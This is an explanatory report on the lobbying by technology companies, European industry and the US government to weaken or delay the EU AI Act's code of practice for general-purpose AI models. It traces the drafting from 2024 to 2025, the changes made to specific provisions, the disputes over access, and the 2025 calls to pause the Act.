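# Lobbying, US pressure and the calls to delay the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

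## The AI Act, its voluntary code and the original deadlines

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages over the following three years. The law also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document that shows the companies developing these models how to meet their duties under it. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

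Technology companies, European industry and the US government pressed the EU to weaken or postpone the code, the AI Act, or both, while the experts were drafting the code and for more than a year afterwards. Civil society groups complained of unequal access and diluted rules. Much of the argument depends on which duties were already law without the code, and on which deadline applied to each duty.

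### Duties for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, and the rules for a system depend on what people use it for. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

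General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can be used in a recipe app and a hiring tool. The rules for them therefore apply to the model itself, whatever its use, as the European Commission explained in its March 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. They bind the "provider", the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model, so they cover the large American developers.

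Every provider has four duties under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and supply this on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules.
- It must give documentation to "downstream" companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand its limits and can meet their own duties under the Act.
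- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the opt-outs by which rightsholders withhold their works from data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they make the weights and architecture public. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model carries systemic risk.

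Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples are models making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and people having trouble keeping control of autonomous models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). In early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies doing it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for instance because they have very many users, and it can change the threshold.

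*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that they will reach it.

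The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches of their duties, for misleading answers to its questions, or for refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate. It can also demand that a provider reduce a risk or recall the model from the market.

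### Why the detail went into a code

These articles are short and leave a lot open. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. That is partly the result of a bargain late in the negotiations.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on what negotiators then called foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments wanted no rules for these models in the law itself. They proposed a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the underlying technology. The European Parliament wanted binding rules in the text.

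Negotiators reached a provisional compromise in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. All models would have binding requirements, with more for the riskier ones. Codes would complement these rules rather than replace them, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*. When the final deal was reached, the European Commission announced in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* that codes of practice would "operationalise" the duties for the most powerful models, and that industry, scientists and civil society would help develop them.

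The three governments did not prevent binding rules, but they got a version of the code they had wanted. Much of the law's practical content was still to be written in that code, which companies would help to shape. This probably explains why there was so much lobbying over the code, even though signing it was voluntary.

### What signing changes

The code's legal basis is Article 56 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), under which the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission says the code adds no duties to those in the Act and only describes one way of meeting them.

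A provider that signs can point to the code as evidence of compliance. The Commission concentrates on checking whether the company keeps its commitments, and takes those commitments into account if it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidance on signing, the Commission expects such a company to report its measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can opt out of individual chapters, but they lose the benefit of signing for those chapters. They can withdraw from the code at any time.

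Because of the gap analysis, even companies that reject the code are likely to be judged against it, so a provider that did not intend to sign still had reason to try to influence its wording.

Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, gives companies that follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming they comply with the law. Signing the code does not give companies this presumption, but the code serves as a weaker substitute until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists.

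It was also somewhat unclear how the code would gain even this limited effect. Under Article 56 as first adopted, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it through a formal implementing act giving it "general validity" across the EU. In its March 2025 answers, the Commission made the code's usefulness as evidence depend on the implementing act. Its later guidance on signing required only the adequacy assessment, which is much quicker.

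The final code adds detail to the AI Act's requirements, as shown in Caitlin Andrews's summary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP (*European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Article 53 of the Act calls for a copyright policy, and signatories to the code promise not to circumvent paywalls and to have their web crawlers skip sites known for publishing pirated works. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risk. To do this, signatories write down which risks they would accept and estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tiers.

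### The drafting procedure

Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held a public consultation that drew about 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). They came from model providers, downstream companies, civil society groups and universities, among others.

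Thirteen independent experts in computer science, AI governance and law wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office had selected them from applicants. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, one with assessing it, one with reducing it by technical means, and one with governing it inside companies.

After the chairs published a draft, participants commented in meetings or in writing, usually within about two weeks, and the chairs revised it. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page justified these workshops by describing providers as the code's main addressees. Article 56 gives this arrangement some support, since it lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code,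 while civil society, academics and other industry "may support the process". Civil society groups later objected to the difference in access.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. It drew on the consultation and one workshop with providers (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and participants had until 28 November to comment. The second draft followed on 19 December. The third, on 11 March 2025, had a simpler structure, with two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and sixteen on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). This draft was supposed to open the last round before publication in May.

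The final version came out on 10 July, almost ten weeks late, in three chapters called Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. By then the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

On 18 July the Commission published separate guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, and on 24 July it published the template for the training-data summary, the law firm Paul, Weiss reported. By law, every provider must use the template, including those that don't sign the code.

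### The original calendar

The dates below are those of the Act as adopted in 2024. They come from *Article 113*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original provision, and from the European Commission's account of enforcement in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

| Date | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice due | |
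| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for newly released models | |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce the duties, including with fines | Rules start for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties start for models released before 2 August 2025 | Rules start for AI built into regulated products |

The timetable already included a grace year for general-purpose models. The duties became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them during the first year. It also promised that, during that year, the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment immediately.

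If the experts had not finished the code by 2 August 2025, the duties would still have applied from that date, and the Commission could have issued "common rules" of its own. The law had allowed providers three months to prepare between the code's publication and the start of the duties, but because the code was late, they got a little over three weeks.

That complaint is reasonable, but it concerns only the middle column of the table. The code does not cover the high-risk rules. A company selling CV-sorting software would rely on harmonised standards for those, and its deadline was a year later. Calls for delay often failed to separate the two sets of rules. Claims Journal's *EU* (2025) reported that at the start of July 2025 Google, Meta, the French model developer Mistral, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and several EU governments were asking for a delay to the AI Act, partly because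 there was no code of practice yet. The missing code could justify more time for Google, Meta and Mistral as model providers, but it is a much weaker reason to postpone the rules on hiring software or medical devices. To justify postponing those, companies would need an argument about the standards. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk dates but kept the August 2025 date for general-purpose models, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms.

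The two sets of rules are linked in one way. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model needs the model provider's documentation to meet its own duties, which is partly why Article 53 requires the provider to supply it. Poor or late documentation could therefore make the high-risk deadline harder to meet. This is a reason to get the general-purpose duties working first, and it gives little support to postponing both.

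## Company demands and civil society complaints during drafting, November 2024 to June 2025

For most of the drafting period, the companies that build general-purpose models tried to change the code's requirements. Postponing the code, or the AI Act itself, became a main demand only later. The companies lobbied both the AI Office and national governments, whose representatives on the AI Board would help judge whether the code was adequate. Some of the lobbying of national governments is public because Germany requires lobbyists to upload the position papers they send to ministries to the federal parliament's register.

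### The companies' case

Two papers in the register set out the case well, one on the second draft and one on the third. Each author's name appears in the register entry but not in the paper's text. Google Germany sent the first, a two-page summary, to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025. The paper's register entry, Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists six papers on the code sent to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025, the longest of which is 102 pages.

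Google Germany complained in its short paper *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) that the code's second draft went far beyond the Act and revived ideas that legislators had already debated and rejected. It objected to giving exact parameter counts and details of its training infrastructure and energy use, which it said would create security vulnerabilities. It also said that giving details of data licensing and processing would expose trade secrets, and that compulsory third-party risk assessments could leak intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Google wanted size bands instead of exact parameter counts, and only "reasonable efforts" on copyright opt-outs and on checking datasets acquired from others. It told the ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups, although the AI Office had picked the chairs as independent experts.

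Microsoft's five-page paper is milder in tone and much more specific, with suggested amendments measure by measure. The register entry, Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows that the company sent it to the Economy Ministry on 8 April 2025. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft Deutschland welcomed the new transparency section and still saw the code as a potentially practical way to show compliance. But it wanted to drop the reporting of "near-misses", since the Act covers only confirmed incidents, and to limit multilingual testing to languages a provider claims to support. It also objected to a risk report due four weeks after a provider first notifies the Commission of a model, arguing that training would usually not have finished by then, so the report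 would be incomplete and misleading.

More generally, Microsoft argued that a provider can test what its model can do, but that many harms depend on the system someone builds with it, which the Act regulates separately. It therefore asked the chairs to limit the list of systemic risks to those a provider can assess in the model alone.

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The paper is quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. Meta's top lobbyist also said the company would not sign without significant changes. The chairs had made some large concessions by the time the final code came out, but CCIA Europe, a trade association that speaks for large technology companies, said that day that the code "still imposes a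 disproportionate burden on AI providers".

The complaint that the code exceeded the Act was strongest on external testing. Microsoft pointed to Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which lets providers use internal or external testing as appropriate. A code that makes external testing the norm narrows that choice. In the code's defence, signing is voluntary, and a code that repeated Articles 53 and 55 word for word would be useless. But a company that refuses to sign still faces the gap analysis against the code, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), saw signs in the code's structure that it could inspire binding rules later.

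Part of the trade-secret argument is weaker, because Google's paper did not distinguish between information for the public and information for regulators. A competitor could benefit from a published summary of training data, but mostly not from a description of a model's architecture in the AI Office's files, unless it leaked.

### Four provisions from the second draft to the final code

The companies got some but not all of what they asked for. The table tracks four provisions they wanted removed or softened.

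| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Result for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Systemic risk that signatories must assess | Risk "for potential consideration" | Not on the list of risks that signatories must always assess | Mostly won |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No commitment | Won |
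| Outside assessment of models | Required | Required | Required, with exceptions | Mostly lost |
| Harmful manipulation | Systemic risk that signatories must assess | Same | Same | Lost |

The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which signatories would have to assess and reduce, and an optional group for them to consider. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google and Microsoft both asked to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" into the optional group, and the third draft did so. Signatories would have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group that took part in the drafting, objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable.

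The final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also go through a wider process to identify other systemic risks. The code still mentions fundamental rights and non-discrimination as part of that process, but a provider can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and assess it no further.

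There is a reasonable case for this, because whether a model discriminates often depends on what someone uses it for, and the Act has separate rules for hiring and credit scoring. But those rules fall on companies further down the chain, which did not choose the training data and may not be able to correct a bias that came from it. In an open letter about the third draft, civil society organisations similarly protested against leaving assessment solely to downstream companies.

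Copyright was the most contested subject. The employers' federation BusinessEurope told a Swedish ministry that it was the "make or break" chapter. A person at a non-profit working on AI governance told the two campaign groups that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. The second draft would have had signatories carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft argued that this would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law by making them show that they had complied.

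The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". In February, Google had recommended making due diligence subject to "reasonable efforts". The phrase is common in contracts and regulations, so the similarity may suggest Google's influence but doesn't establish it. The final code dropped the commitment. Its commitments on lawful access and opt-outs cover only the signatories' own web crawling, so a company that obtains a dataset collected by someone else promises nothing under the code about how it was collected, although copyright law still applies.

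Some changes to the copyright chapter went against the companies. The third draft replaced the second draft's ban on copyright-infringing uses with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final text is firmer than the third draft, committing signatories to proportionate technical safeguards against such output and requiring them to prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

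Microsoft wanted the code to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it, and only when a model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them itself, and the provider can find qualified assessors. It argued that such assessors were few and that the science of testing models was young, and both points were fair in April 2025.

The final code nonetheless generally requires independent external evaluation. A signatory can do without it if the new model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. These exceptions resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions. The code does not include the second, an exception for developers with enough in-house expertise. That exception would have mattered most, because any large developer could have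 claimed it and the requirement would have bound almost nobody.

Microsoft asked the chairs to move harmful manipulation from the list of compulsory risks to one of two appendices that signatories would only be encouraged to consider. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a product is set up, that it is hard to measure in the model alone, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative systems. The chairs kept manipulation among the four compulsory risks.

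Discrimination came off the compulsory list while manipulation stayed on it, although much the same objection applies to both, that the risk arises in the product and not in the model. This difference is hard to explain by industry capture alone. Either the chairs judged the two cases differently on their merits, or pressure worked better on one than on the other.

A smaller dispute, over energy data, continued after the drafting ended. Google had called the demand for this data disproportionate. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption, but the final code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. In October 2025 the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that this exemption violated the law, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy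 disclosure application* (2025). The Commission had told him that it could only judge the code as a whole and could not amend it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify that position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims, according to the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

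### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025. They had interviewed people inside the process, several of them anonymously, and obtained lobby papers companies had sent to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and used them to get a much weaker code.

The two groups' best evidence concerns the workshops that the chairs held only for model providers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. Sources told the groups that the AI Office had promised to send minutes to the other participants but did not.

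Some 350 other organisations could take part only through working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where other participants could vote them up, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, and could react to speakers only with emojis. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and got one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

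The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) for Euronews. The claim about channels is hard to accept, since the Commission's own web page described workshops held only for providers and explained why. A better defence would have been that Article 56 gives providers a more direct role than civil society, and that the Commission could have involved civil society less than it did. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access.

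Another reply is that model providers made up only about 5% of participants. Google made a similar complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The 5% figure is plausible: if fifteen companies were nearly half of the invited providers, there were a little over thirty providers, out of nearly 400 approved organisations and about 1,000 people.

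But the count is a poor measure of influence, because the drafting did not work by majority vote. Thirty companies meeting with the chairs can easily have more influence than 350 organisations voting on questions in an app. The count also leaves out trade associations and companies that were not model providers. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy groups, put industry as a whole at nearly half of participants and civil society organisations at 11%.

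The investigation also reported that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording when they asked for discrimination to be downgraded. This claim rests on the two groups' reading of confidential papers. Google's short paper in the German register does not mention discrimination, and Microsoft wrote its April paper after the third draft had made the change. If the wording was identical, the companies almost certainly coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's draft. Competitors often do this in Brussels, and it would not by itself explain why the chairs agreed.

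Together, these facts are good evidence that access was unequal and that some of the changes companies asked for appeared in the next draft, but much weaker evidence that the companies' access caused those changes. The chairs had hundreds of written submissions, and may have accepted some of the legal arguments because they found them convincing. The political mood had also changed. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised that the code would create no "extra burden", and in April the US government wrote to the Commission opposing the code. Any of these could have led to the same edits. The missing workshop minutes, or the chairs' reasons for each change, would help to show which did.

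Participants sent their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked on the final text in private for more than three months. On 30 June, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The article is an opinion piece by critics of the companies. If they were right, this access was probably more valuable to the companies than the workshops, because outsiders could not see the text and respond to it.

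### Objections from MEPs, journalists and authors

In March 2025 a group of current and former members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the Act, wrote to Virkkunen to express "grave concern" about the drafts, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The group included Brando Benifei, one of the rapporteurs who had steered the Act through Parliament. They said the drafts were watering down the Act and overturning what legislators had intended.

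Google said that the code brought back duties the legislators had rejected, while the MEPs said in their letter that it removed protections the legislators had agreed. Both could be partly right, since Google's complaint was mainly about testing and disclosure and the MEPs' was about fundamental rights. The negotiators' memories deserve some weight, but they do not settle what the Act means. The text they adopted left the list of systemic risks largely open, so the chairs ended up deciding it.

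Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, left the process. It had warned that deepfakes, propaganda and language models that systematically produce inaccurate information threatened the public's right to reliable information. Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative told the investigators that by taking part they let the AI Office "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further if they left. A company's threat not to sign carried more weight than a civil society walkout, because the code would have been close to worthless without the major developers' signatures.

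Authors and publishers complained about both procedure and substance. The European Writers' Council, a federation of writers' associations, complained privately to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she noted the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up later to find allies. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. The council endorsed the investigation's findings in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), a statement released the day the investigation was published, and described the procedures as flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

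The writers wanted developers to disclose, title by title, which works they had used. Without such a list, they argued, an author cannot file a complaint or check whether a company has respected an opt-out. The third draft instead weakened the commitments to publish information about opt-outs. The NGO Open Future warned that it also left many ways of collecting data outside the code, including downloading pirated books. Meta had already used LibGen, a library of 7.5 million pirated books, to train its Llama 3 model. The final code commits developers who sign it to keep their crawlers away from piracy sites, which partly answers the objection, but it does not give authors the list they asked for.

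### The consultants and the Ombudsman

To help run the drafting, the AI Office also hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about the arrangement to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

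Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had commercial ties to large technology companies. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which sells generative AI services and partners with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay CEPS €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

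According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions, but did not write the code. They also reviewed or summarised written comments that fed into the drafting, and a slanted summary could have affected the text without anyone noticing. The two groups offered no evidence that this happened. They complained that EU rules should have kept out a contractor with such interests. They could point to a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned against awarding policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

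Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He still thought the ties were politically problematic, and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission did not reply before publication.

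The Ombudsman appears not to have published a decision on the complaint. In spring 2026 Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and the gap between the Act and the code on matters such as energy reporting. None was about the consultants. The Ombudsman does not open an inquiry into every complaint, so she may have declined this one or closed it earlier.

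## Calls for a pause and the Commission's refusal, February to August 2025

The US government criticised European technology rules in general before it turned to the code. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He also criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US government made a specific request about AI two months later.

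In the same month, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at an event in Brussels. He said the administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that "we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience", according to *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg article by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli.

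### The US Mission's letter

In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the code's third draft, as the regulatory news service MLex first reported on 25 April. The Mission argued that the EU should not adopt the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). By 29 April MLex had seen a detailed commentary and described the approach as an official démarche, a formal diplomatic request. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US government wanted the Commission to pause the AI Act, or at least fix the code. The US wanted the code to be more flexible and less prescriptive, follow the Act more closely, protect trade secrets better, and clarify its relationship with EU copyright law.

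The letter was not public, so nearly everything known about its contents comes from the press. The Commission confirmed to Bloomberg only that it had received the letter. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Mission found the code excessively burdensome and had offered its own technology experts to explain why. POLITICO obtained the letter and quoted one of its main complaints: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" (Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). Of the three outlets, only MLex reported the request to pause the Act itself.

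Google and Microsoft had already raised most of the Mission's objections with German ministries, complaining that the code went beyond the Act, exposed trade secrets and went too far on copyright. Given Kaplan's remark, the companies probably supplied some of the arguments, although an official could have reached the main objection alone by comparing the draft with the Act. The request for a pause went further than the two companies' papers, which sought changes to the code.

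The companies kept negotiating over the code's wording while their government questioned whether the EU should apply the law at all. An AI Office official said the companies were still "very proactive" and had not pulled back since the change of administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

### From a missed deadline to a demand for delay

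The experts did not finish the code by 2 May, and people gave different reasons. The AI Office official said the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA Europe told POLITICO that the drafters had lost months on debates outside the Act's scope. MLex reported that officials wanted to align the code with the separate guidelines on general-purpose models, and to win over the major AI companies amid the US pressure (Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*).

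These explanations are compatible. But if MLex was right, the Commission let the code run late partly to satisfy the companies, and the delay then became the best argument for postponing the law. Some governments wanted more time for other reasons. Spain called for a comprehensive revision before adoption, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. STM, an association of academic publishers, was among the rightsholders who thought the draft was too weak.

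The phrase "stop the clock" came from corporate sustainability law. Earlier in 2025 the EU had postponed parts of its sustainability rules with a short directive, which went from proposal to publication in less than seven weeks, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025). The EU could evidently change a law's dates quickly if it left changes to the substance for later.

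Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, brought the idea to ministers. In a note of 2 June, it suggested reusing the mechanism for technology laws, including the AI Act, "if compliance tools like standards are not available". Covington described this as a reported Polish proposal for delay, but in the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), the presidency presented it as one of many stakeholder ideas for further analysis. The stakeholders were not a very balanced group, since the presidency listed thirteen industry associations and alliances and Commission officials for its April roundtable, but nobody from civil society.

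Ministers discussed the note on 6 June under "any other business" and took no decision, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2025). Their positions were far apart:

- Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted two more years. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, understood him to mean every part of the Act not yet in force, while heise online's *AI Regulation* mentioned only some parts.
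- Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late.
- Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules.
- Spain's minister, Oscar López, supported simplification but not deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said.

Virkkunen, speaking for the Commission, said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She also complained that the discussion was creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to engage. She was probably right, and her own remark about postponement likely added to the uncertainty.

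Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, took a more careful position in an interview a few days later. He wanted any delay to depend on whether the compliance tools were ready, meaning the code for general-purpose models and technical standards for high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025) also reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that the Commission's internal discussions had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

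Standerski admitted that the timing did not work for general-purpose models, since their providers' duties started in August and the Commission planned to propose its amendments only in the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the law. This would have done little for model providers, because the AI Office, not the member states, enforces their duties.

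By late June CCIA Europe was openly calling for a pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules "confusing" and also asked for one before a meeting of EU leaders, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*.

### The letter of 3 July

The best-known request came from European business. On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative, a corporate alliance launched at the Paris summit and led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop", starting before the Act's main duties took effect.

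They named both the general-purpose duties and the high-risk rules. A two-year delay would have moved the general-purpose duties from their original start date of August 2025 to August 2027, and the high-risk rules from August 2026 to August 2028.

Press counts of the signatories vary. The Financial Times counted 44 chief executives, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025), while AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gave 46 and Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* gave 49. The list on the initiative's website now has 58 names. The organisers probably added people after publication, and some journalists may have left out the trade associations, of which the current list has five. Some reports mention 110 companies, but that is the initiative's total number of supporters, most of which did not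 sign.

The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies. No large American technology company was among them, which made the letter politically useful to anyone who wanted a delay. Until then, the lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large US companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. However, more than 150 European managers had made a similar appeal in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act.

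The signatories said companies needed time for "reasonable implementation" while guidelines and standards were unfinished, and the EU needed time for "further simplification of the new rules". They also said that unclear and overlapping regulation was holding back European AI developers and the industries that want to use AI. They did not identify any duty as too costly or unworkable, although they separately offered the Commission "detailed proposals".

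Only a few of the signatories, such as Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, build models that other companies use. The request to pause the rules on general-purpose models is rather odd coming from the rest. Article 53 entitles an aircraft maker or a supermarket chain that builds a product on someone else's model to documentation from the model's provider, and a two-year pause would have postponed that right. The signatories didn't explain why they wanted this. They may have feared becoming providers themselves by modifying models, or may simply have wanted to support the other companies.

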